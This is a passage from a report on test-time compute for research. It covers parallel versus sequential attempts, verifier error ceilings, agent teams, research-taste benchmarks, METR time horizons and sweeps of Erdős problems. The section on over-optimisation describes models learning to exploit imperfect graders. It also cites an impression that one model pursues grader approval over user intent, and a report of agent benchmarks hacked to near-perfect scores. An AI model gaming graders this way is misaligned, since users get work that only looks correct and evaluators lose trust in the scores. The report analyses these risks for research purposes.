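Small software details can matter as much as the choice between parallel and sequential work. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five low-cost models on 350 tasks and counted every call toward the budget, including calls for judging. On programming, making three attempts and asking the model to pick one lowered accuracy by 8.6 points compared with a single attempt. But the model often failed to return a usable choice. When the researchers replayed the same attempts and kept the first available program in those cases, accuracy was 3.6 points higher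 than with a single attempt.

Methods with the same token limit can differ in cost. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with a single answer, 48 with revision and 52 with three attempts and a judge. The last two had the same token limit, but revision cost about 10 cents per problem and the three attempts cost about 18. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well revision would do if it also spent 18 cents per problem.

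### From minutes to days

These puzzles take a model minutes, and they leave out much of what makes research slow. Most revisions in these experiments add no new information, whereas a scientist gets results from the laboratory and a mathematician can test a conjecture on examples. The puzzles also have to be moderately hard to show a difference between methods. Rance and colleagues set aside one experiment because the single models already solved at least 389 of its 400 problems. On Snell and colleagues' hardest problems, nothing helped much, so the methods were hard to tell apart. When a problem takes people years, every short attempt at it usually fails.

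Two recent studies used much longer runs. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended tasks, such as packing shapes tightly or making programs run faster. Every submission received a score, so the researchers could track each agent's best result as it worked.

They compared results using Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, with independent sampling as the yardstick. If one group has n independent attempts and another has m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first group wins with probability n/(n + m). The odds are n to m. A rating difference of D means odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so

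D = 400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Independent sampling therefore gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, whatever the task, provided ties are impossible. An agent that gains more than this is benefiting from its earlier work.

Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, but all had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. They slowed after the software had shortened the agent's history a few times to fit the model's memory. Liu and colleagues then used the point where the rate drops below 400 to decide how to divide 100 million tokens on a shape-packing task. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to win rates of about 82 and 89 percent. As in the package-moving search, runs of intermediate length did best.

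Sharing results between agents may help more than running longer sessions or adding independent ones. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents 12 hours each on 12 tasks, using a 27-billion-parameter model. The agents worked alone, in ten teams of ten, or in one team of 100 (on four tasks only). Team members could read and post notes on a shared forum, and a verifier kept the best result from all the agents.

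Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat the single large team on all four tasks where that team ran. On a task that involved formalising mathematics, the best of the ten teams scored 55 out of 100, while the best of the 100 separate agents scored 19.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N samples is roughly

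μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

The square root grows very slowly with the number of samples, so a higher average can easily make up for fewer samples. On a task of classifying points in a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 (standard deviation 11.8) and a team of ten averaged 79.0 (standard deviation 8.5). An exact version of the formula predicts a best score of about 82 from 100 agents and about 92 from ten teams. The measured advantage was somewhat larger than predicted. A single large team also has a high average, but it provides only one sample.

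The teams' higher average came from sharing notes. On the network task, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1, well below the average ten-agent team given the same time. Extra hours helped much less than sharing. Doubling a single agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents sharing notes for 6 hours gained 5.4 points with the same total agent time. Replacing the forum with a manager that assigned the work made teams perform worse than independent agents on the three tasks shown.

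The evidence for teams is still limited. Each task had only 10 or 11 runs of a ten-agent team, so each result for "the best of ten teams" comes from little more than one set of ten runs. In the largest teams, the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, which may have contributed to their poor results.

Even these runs are very short compared with the seven years a mathematician might spend on a theorem, which at perhaps 2,000 working hours a year is over a thousand times as long as a 12-hour session. We can learn from these experiments what makes long work fail, such as repeated answers and lost history, but not how long a session should be for a better model. If an agent could remember its work well enough to keep exceeding the 400-point rate up to a billion tokens, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions would be a mistake.

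## How is a right answer picked out of thousands?

High coverage is only useful if somebody can pick the right attempt out of 10,000, and an open problem has no answer key.

Some verifiers accept far more wrong answers than others. The table lists the common ones in rough order of reliability, though the order of the last three depends on the task.

| Verifier | How it decides | How a wrong answer gets through |
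|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, such as Lean | Checks every step by computer | Someone stated the theorem wrongly |
| Test suite | Runs a program on chosen inputs | The program fails only on other inputs |
| Majority vote | Takes the most common answer | Many attempts make the same mistake |
| Trained scorer | A model trained on examples rates the answer | The answer looks like a good one |
| Expert judgement | A person reads the answer | The expert misreads it or guesses badly |

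Voting is least useful when right answers are rare, which is when people most need many samples. If one attempt in a thousand is right, the right answer wins only if the wrong answers are so varied that none turns up more often. Voting also requires answers that can be matched with one another, such as numbers, so it can't choose between proofs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) note that the gains from voting soon level off, and that ranking answers with a trained scorer doesn't keep improving with more samples either. They focus on verifiers that accept or reject each attempt separately, because these at least allow someone to keep sampling until an attempt passes.

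### Why more attempts don't fix a leaky verifier

Suppose a share p of attempts is right, and the verifier accepts all of those but also accepts wrong attempts at a rate f. Then a share p of all attempts is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Making more attempts doesn't change the chance that an accepted answer is right. Suppose 0.1 percent of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts all of those and 1 percent of the wrong ones. From 100,000 attempts, it would accept about 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would have about a 9 percent chance of being right. A million attempts would produce ten times as many of each, and the chance would still be about 9 percent.

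To raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 9 to 90 percent with the same model, the verifier would have to accept only about one in 9,000 wrong attempts. Raising p, the chance that an attempt is right, also increases the share. If p is one in a hundred, the share is 50 percent. With a perfect verifier, multiplying a small p by ten helps about as much as making ten times as many attempts. If the verifier accepts some wrong attempts, raising p helps more, because extra attempts can't push accuracy above the share of accepted answers that are right.

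The verifier's errors affect the choice between long and short attempts. Suppose each hour of work on a problem has a constant 1 percent chance of reaching a right answer. A hundred one-hour attempts and a single 100-hour attempt then both have a 63 percent chance of producing one. Suppose also that the long attempt submits only one answer, at the end, and that the verifier accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. An accepted answer from the long attempt is then right more than 99 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for an accepted answer from a short attempt. The long attempt would lose this advantage if it kept sending drafts to the same verifier until one passed, or if the extra hours made its wrong answers more convincing.

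A ceiling of 9 percent can still be useful to someone who can check the accepted answers. About one in eleven is right, so an expert has to read eleven attempts instead of a thousand. That might take an afternoon for short programs, but it could take years for hundred-page proofs.

Selection also matters less with better models. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, working with ordinary research tools, got 98 percent of the final answers right for less than $3 a problem. At that accuracy, almost any verifier would be good enough. The ceiling is a serious limit for problems where p is tiny, which are also the problems where people would most want to run thousands of attempts.

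### Programs that pass the tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests, and other researchers had written extended versions with many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and looked at how many of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones.

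The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling, because GPT-4o's first answers were right more often than those models' accepted ones. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Tasks with poor tests like these caused most of the effect.

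The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones also grew with the number of attempts. The formula doesn't show this growth because it describes one problem at a time. Suppose half the problems in a set have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001, with f = 0.01 for both. After one attempt at each, nearly all the accepted answers are to easy problems, and 97 percent of all accepted answers are right. If the attempts continue until every problem has one accepted answer, half the answers are to hard problems, and only 54 percent of the total are right.

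Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave one point for a right program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one, and treated computing as free. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested this way.

If an accepted answer has probability q of being right, it is worth submitting only when q > (1 − q) × c, or equivalently q > c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the gain from a right one. When c = 4, q must exceed 80 percent, so someone facing the 9 percent ceiling should not submit anything, however cheap the attempts are. When the penalty is small, some of the models could make many more attempts before the losses outweighed the gains.

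These were small tasks and the models are now old, so the particular limits are weak evidence about current agents. The study also used tests written by people. A company would often have a model write them, and these results don't show whether that would be better or worse. Grading with separate tests still matters, though, because Stroebl and colleagues would have seen none of this if they had graded the programs with the same tests they used to choose them. Any laboratory that reports its samples' scores on the verifier that selected them will miss the same problem.

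### Adding more checks

If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, an obvious fix is to add another verifier. With p = 0.001, an attempt starts with odds of 1 to 999 of being right. A check that accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones multiplies those odds by 100, to about 1 to 10. A second check of the same quality would raise them to about 10 to 1, and a third to about 1,000 to 1, making three mediocre verifiers as effective as one that is nearly perfect.

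But the multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently. Suppose one in ten of the wrong answers that pass the first check contains an error that none of the other checks can detect. Then at least 0.1 percent of wrong answers pass every check, no matter how many there are, and an accepted answer is never more than about 50 percent likely to be right.

Language models that judge one another's work probably share errors. In the *Artificial Hivemind* experiments, different models gave similar answers to open-ended requests, though this is only indirect evidence that they would overlook the same errors. Combining different kinds of checks should work better, because a test suite and a careful reader are less likely to miss the same bug than two test suites written by the same model.

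Scientific American describes a system for research mathematics in which a ChatGPT model, when stuck, can consult a "council" of other companies' models. It solved six or seven of ten problems, the most of any system compared. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told the magazine that running the overlapping models sometimes cost almost $1,000 and still produced a wrong answer. The council probably helped, but agreement among several models is poor evidence that an answer is right.

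### When the top score goes to a cheat

When a verifier can only accept or reject answers, more attempts at a problem do not change the maximum achievable accuracy. Best-of-n sampling with a scoring rule can do worse, because it always submits the highest-scoring answer, which may exploit a flaw in the rule.

Imagine that 1 percent of attempts are right and get 9 points out of 10. Ordinary wrong answers get fewer. One attempt in 10,000 happens on some quirk, such as a confident phrase that the scorer overrates, and gets 10 points while being wrong. The submitted answer is right when the pile contains a right answer and no cheat, which has probability

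(1 − 0.0001)^n − (1 − 0.0101)^n

| Attempts | Chance that the pile contains a right answer | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 500 | 99% | 94% |
| 1,000 | ~100% | 90% |
| 10,000 | ~100% | 37% |
| 100,000 | ~100% | less than 0.01% |

The scorer seems excellent for the first few hundred attempts. But if someone tested it on 100 attempts and then generated 100,000, the answer it picked would almost certainly be wrong, even though the scores would be higher than ever.

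This is called *over-optimisation*. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues of how optimising against a trained scorer can lower true performance. In the example, the best number of attempts is about 460, but finding that number requires knowing how common the cheats are. The scorer can't detect them, so in practice a laboratory would need a second, better verifier to grade some of the winners.

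Cheats may become more common, because Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses. Each sample would then be more likely to be a cheat. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives an impression, not a measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. Graders do seem easy to exploit. Awesome Agents Weekly's *Benchmarks broken, AI finds zero-days at scale* links to a report that UC Berkeley researchers got near-perfect scores on eight major agent benchmarks, under a headline that all such benchmarks can be hacked.

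### Can models judge research?

Much of research has no automatic test for right answers. Someone has to decide which proposals to fund before anyone runs an experiment, and a laboratory that can generate thousands of proposals overnight needs that judgement more than a laboratory with ten.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can supply it in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. In each of the final test's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher's scores after discussion were at least two points apart, and that researcher felt strongly confident about both. The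 model being tested has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60 percent of the time, and the other models ranged down to about 41 percent. People would agree an estimated 77 percent of the time, based on the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the test gives little evidence about which models are better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

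Some of this is a failure to follow instructions rather than a lack of taste. When both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite being instructed not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5's accuracy was 69 percent. The models also judged alone, whereas the researchers whose preferences they had to predict had discussed theirs with each other.

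The experts didn't agree very well either. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Counting only strongly confident judgements after discussion raised this to 68 percent, and Baig and colleagues reached 77 percent partly by keeping only pairs with a large gap in scores. In 17 percent of the disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 23 percent the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. The test measures agreement with experts, so it can't show whether the experts were right about which projects would succeed.

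Even 77 percent accuracy in pairwise comparisons is too low to reliably find the best proposal in a large pool. Suppose a judge runs a knockout tournament among 1,024 proposals, and the better proposal wins each match with probability q. The best proposal has to win ten matches, so it wins the tournament with probability q^10. That is about 7 percent for q = 0.77 and 0.6 percent for q = 0.6, compared with 0.1 percent for a random draw. Real matches would vary in difficulty, and the winner would usually be better than average, but a laboratory that generated a thousand ideas to find one outstanding project would probably miss it.

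Fable 5 judged better with more reasoning, scoring 48 percent at its lowest reasoning effort and 60 percent at its highest. The other models did not improve consistently. If Fable 5's gain holds up, a laboratory with many proposals might do better to use more of its computing to reason about each one and less to generate new ones.

### Doesn't long work need judgement too?

A defender of many short attempts could reply that sustained work has the same problem. A long project requires choosing what to try next at every step, usually without a verifier to check the choice. If a judge who is right 77 percent of the time makes five such choices in a row, all five are right only about 27 percent of the time. Sampling at least postpones the judgement to the end, and a proof checker removes most of the need for it.

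The reply is right that long work needs judgement, but someone who chooses an experiment gets to see the result. A poor choice wastes a day, and they usually learn something from it about what to do next, so the five choices need not all be right. Someone picking from a pile of finished answers may never learn that they chose wrong.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this step-by-step judgement on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported back, and the model designed the next one. The model could continue until it had used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or until 120 hours had passed. Twenty-four human experts worked on the same problems, and the best human attempt at each one was the baseline.

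The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, which means it needed less than half the experimental computing that the experts did to reach the same score. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1. A run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

This result is very different from TASTE's. Feedback is one likely reason, but Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in the TASTE results, and the subjects differ. The problems in *TasteVal* also came with a score to improve, so the models never had to decide whether a problem was worth working on. Still, the result suggests that models can now direct a chain of experiments well when each experiment returns a number. That weakens the reply, because a lack of good judgement then does more harm when choosing among untested proposals than when working through experiments in order.

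### What a proof checker leaves open

The other reply is that exact checking keeps spreading. As people and AI systems write more of mathematics in Lean, they can check more new claims by computer, and engineers can prove that a program meets a written specification instead of relying on tests. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, f is zero and the ceiling disappears. A proof checker can even reject some correct proofs without much harm, because further attempts will make up for the loss.

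Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but not that the statement is the one somebody had in mind. For example, mathematicians conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, that differ by two. In other words, for every number N there is a number p such that p is greater than N, and p and p + 2 are both prime. A careless translation might instead state that for every N there is a p such that, *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. This is trivially true because p = 0 is never greater than N, so the condition after "if" is never met. Lean would correctly accept a proof of it that is only a line or two long.

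Massive sampling is very good at finding such loopholes. If the real theorem takes a hundred pages to prove and the faulty version takes one line, the first accepted proof will almost certainly be of the faulty version. In the ceiling formula, that proof counts as a wrong answer that passes every time. The remedy takes little work when all the attempts are at one theorem, because an expert can check the statement once, before the first attempt. If each attempt states its own theorem, the expert has to check a statement for every attempt.

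A proof checker also doesn't measure whether a result matters. Lean accepts a correct proof whether it shows that 2 + 2 = 4 or settles a century-old question. The forum user frmsaul (2026) makes a similar point about AI safety in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. People can hand AI the tasks that have an easily checked number, but they still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number.

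Two studies from November 2026 found models weaker at this part of research, though neither measured importance directly. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. A low score doesn't prove bad taste, because a proposal that nobody pursued could still be good.

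In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) judged AI models against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

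## How do people and AI agents gain from extra time?

RE-Bench, which the Berkeley nonprofit METR released in November 2024, was an early test of how much people and AI agents each gain from extra hours on the same research problem. According to the trade site AI CERTs, human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at its seven machine-learning tasks, such as making a piece of code for AI chips run faster. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-preview, with the same hardware and scoring rules as the experts.

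METR gave human experts and AI agents a total time budget for each task and counted the best score from any attempt within it. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored about twice as high as the best agents.

Neither the experts nor the agents worked for 32 hours continuously, so the comparison at 32 hours doesn't show that people make better use of long stretches of work. The experts' total came from four separate 8-hour sessions, and the agents' came from a larger number of shorter runs, some of only 30 minutes. The experts improved between 2 and 8 hours by continuing their own work, but their gains between 8 and 32 hours came from parallel sampling, with people instead of models.

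Some of that later gain would appear even if people and agents used time equally well. If scores follow a normal distribution, experts going from one session to the best of four would gain about one standard deviation on average. Agents with half-hour runs would go from 16 runs to 64 and gain only about 0.6 standard deviations, because each extra sample helps less than the last. The experts also weren't working entirely without AI, since *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let them use language models.

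Models have improved a lot since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They are weaker at work that a program can't score. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

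A better model can also save hours of human work. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus achieved in eight. The study covered only one task, but on that task the better model helped nearly as much as doubling the time.

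### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's best-known measure is an agent's *50 percent time horizon*, the task length at which the agent has an estimated 50 percent chance of success. To determine a task's length, METR times skilled professionals on it and averages their successful attempts. It then estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's results on tasks of different lengths.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It also notes that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows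 what has already been tried.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate that it is up to 27 hours for public models, measured on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks at that time were long enough to challenge the model. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, though the doubling time would barely change.

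Tasks also don't always get harder for AI at the same rate as the time they take people increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily for longer tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

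Horizons may be far shorter on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

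### A half-life for agents

An AI agent that can do an eight-hour task often can't do a 16-hour one. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple reason. If the agent has a 50 percent chance of getting through the first eight hours without a fatal mistake, and the same chance for the next eight, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through all 16.

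In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. (The hazard rates earlier in this report were chances of success, whereas this one is a chance of failure.) If h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

so h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The agent can complete tasks about a third as long as h with 80 percent reliability, and tasks about a seventieth as long with 99 percent reliability.

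METR's early data fitted Ord's model reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, compared with the 19 minutes the model predicts for the latter. Across the agents Ord looked at, his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026) tested the same idea in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, using 50 problems from a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. They based each problem's length on the times of the five fastest human solvers. For each of 22 AI systems, they sorted the problems by length into six groups and fitted an exponential curve to the groups' success rates. The median R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was 0.92. R² was 0.99 for GPT-5.4, with a half-life of about four hours,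 but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1.

The good fit is weaker evidence for Ord's explanation than it seems. Holmes and Schmitt point out that these puzzles usually depend on finding one mathematical idea, and little work remains after that where a system could make a mistake. They also had to leave out any group of problems that a system never solved, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the results provide the least evidence about the hardest problems.

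### A year's work in one attempt

Someone who works full time for a year puts in about 2,000 hours. Suppose an agent with a 27-hour horizon attempts a whole task of that length many times. Its chance of success halves with every 27 hours of task length, and 2,000/27 is about 74, so each attempt has a 2^(−74) chance of success. The first success would take about 2 × 10^22 attempts on average.

If the horizon were 108 hours, the project would be about 18.5 half-lives long and would take about 380,000 attempts. Reaching that horizon would require two doublings, which would take about seven months at METR's current rate. Without those doublings, the project would take about 5 × 10^16 times as many attempts.

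This assumes that every attempt starts from nothing, that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that a perfect verifier recognises any success. It also assumes that the failure rate stays constant far beyond the lengths anyone has tested.

The longest task that k attempts have an even chance of completing has a length L that satisfies (1 − 2^(−L/h))^k = 1/2. When k is large, this gives

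L ≈ h × log₂(1.44k)

Doubling the number of attempts adds one half-life to L, while doubling the half-life doubles L.

| Attempts | Longest task with a 27-hour horizon | Longest task with a 108-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 hours | 108 hours |
| 10 | 105 hours | 421 hours |
| 1,000 | 283 hours | 1,133 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 552 hours | 2,210 hours |

The first few attempts help a lot. Ten attempts with the shorter horizon achieve almost as much as one attempt with the longer horizon. Beyond ten attempts, each tenfold increase adds only about 90 hours.

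The same arithmetic limits how much cheaper computing helps. The forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility* points out that a person's cost rises in proportion to a task's length, whereas an agent's cost per success rises exponentially. If one attempt costs a thousandth of what a person would charge, an agent with a 27-hour half-life is cheaper for tasks up to about 270 hours. If attempts become another thousand times cheaper, the limit rises only to about 540 hours.

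Measured token use has not risen so steeply, but the measurements come from easier problems. Holmes and Schmitt divided all the tokens a system used on a problem, including those in failed attempts, by its number of right answers. For 20 of 25 systems, the tokens per right answer rose less than proportionally with the time people needed. With GPT-5.4, a problem that took people ten times as long needed only about 4.4 times as many tokens. But the comparison excluded problems that a system solved less than half the time. On the remaining problems, failures can at most roughly double the tokens per right answer, and the exponential growth matters only on harder ones.

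The number of attempts is also extremely sensitive to the horizon. If the 27-hour horizon is too low by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considers, the project needs about five billion attempts, and if it is too high by the same factor, about 2 × 10^51.

### Does the failure rate really stay constant?

Ord has since changed his view. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution. The estimates of the distribution's shape parameter, c, for AI agents clustered around 0.6 and were all below 1, which means that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Newer models had lower failure rates overall, but c had hardly changed.

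For people, c was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50 percent horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord had already noticed that people's success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. About half of METR's human attempts succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, only about 6 percent would succeed at 12-hour tasks, but more than 20 percent did. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. It is also possible that each person has a constant failure rate but some people's rates are much lower, so the successes on long tasks come mostly from them.

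These curves are hard to tell apart near the 50 percent horizon, but differ enormously at 2,000 hours. METR's own curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets the steepness. A value of about 1 matches the two horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table applies each curve to the year-long project, using 1/p as the number of attempts.

| Curve | Attempts with a 27-hour horizon | Attempts with a 108-hour horizon |
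|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 2 × 10^22 | 380,000 |
| Weibull, c = 0.6 (typical of agents) | 9,700 | 54 |
| Weibull, c = 0.37 (typical of people) | 30 | 8 |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 75 | 20 |

Ord reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. If METR's curve also held at 2,000 hours, a laboratory could complete a year-long project with 75 attempts, which would be a strong case for parallel sampling.

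However, p in METR's curve is an average over many tasks, as is Tao's 1 or 2 percent for open problems, so some tasks may need far more than 75 attempts and others only one.

METR's results for GPT-5 show that tasks differ in this way. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, six attempts solve about 66 percent of the tasks. The pass@k formula, applied to the average success rate of 50 percent, would give 98 percent. However, METR normally makes only six runs per task, so GPT-5 might solve some of the tasks it always failed if it had a hundred attempts.

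Averaging over easier and harder tasks may also explain part of the apparent fall in the failure rate, so the table's smaller numbers can't be used as the number of attempts a particular project would need.

### Keeping the work that succeeded

The assumption that each attempt starts from scratch matters even more than the shape of the curve. Suppose the year-long project can be divided into 74 stages of about 27 hours, and a perfect verifier checks each stage before the next begins. With a constant failure rate, each stage succeeds half the time and takes two tries on average. The whole project then takes about 148 tries, equivalent to 4,000 hours of human work, instead of 2 × 10^22 attempts at the full 2,000-hour project.

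Parallel runs can still help within each stage. If ten agents try every stage at once, at least one succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, and the project gets through all 74 stages without repeating any about 93 percent of the time. This approach takes ten times the work of a single flawless run, but no more time.

Real projects rarely have such clean stages, because someone has to know the stages before the project is finished. Few projects have a perfect verifier either.

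Holmes and Schmitt provide some evidence about software that helps a model work in steps, for example by dividing up a problem or trying again after a failure. On the website's puzzles, GPT-5 had a horizon of 0.56 hours by itself and 1.44 hours with such software. Grok 4 Fast's horizon rose from 0.32 to 1.73 hours. The versions with and without the software also differed in their tools and number of attempts, so we can't attribute the gain to saved work alone.

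## Which kinds of discovery have come from breadth?

Breadth has produced discoveries in three kinds of work: running models through long lists of open problems and keeping the few successes, searching for mathematical objects that a program can score, and dividing up large jobs whose parts were known in advance.

Going through a list isn't parallel sampling, because each attempt is at a different problem. If one attempt solves problem i with probability p_i, then one attempt at each of N problems solves an average of

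p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_N

problems. It makes no difference how the chances are spread. With an average chance of 2 percent, a list of 4,000 problems yields about 80 solutions, whether every problem has a 2 percent chance or 80 are certain and the rest are hopeless. The same 4,000 attempts at a single problem can solve only that problem, or nothing if it is one of the hopeless ones. A sweep can therefore succeed with a model that nearly always fails, provided nobody minds which problems it solves.

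### The Erdős problems

The best-documented sweeps cover problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of them when he died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website since 2023. In August 2026, the site listed 565 as solved and 652 as open. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains that the problems vary enormously in difficulty and that most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do comparatively well.

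A problem counts as open on the site if nobody has found a published solution, so some "open" problems were solved in papers that have been overlooked. AI's first successes came from finding these solutions. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems marked open for which the model found published solutions, and ten more for which it found partial progress.

In December 2025, two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little headway when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problems sound easier. On Christmas morning they announced a solution to problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published one in 1977. By January 4 they had a solution to problem 728 that nobody could find in the literature. Price's method includes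 some sequential work, because he has a fresh copy of the chatbot check each answer and repeats this until one seems to hold up.

Google DeepMind ran a larger sweep that same month and published its failures too. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave 700 open problems to Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and checks them itself. It returned 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could definitely grade 200 of these:

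- 137 were wrong.
- 50 were correct answers to a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, mostly because nobody had told Aletheia which definitions the site uses for ambiguous terms.
- 8 matched solutions already in the literature.
- 5 seemed to be new, though three of them settled only part of a problem.

The slowest part was finding out whether each solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem, which took longer than checking the proofs. The number of new solutions fell from nine to five as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. Quanta Magazine later put the number at four.

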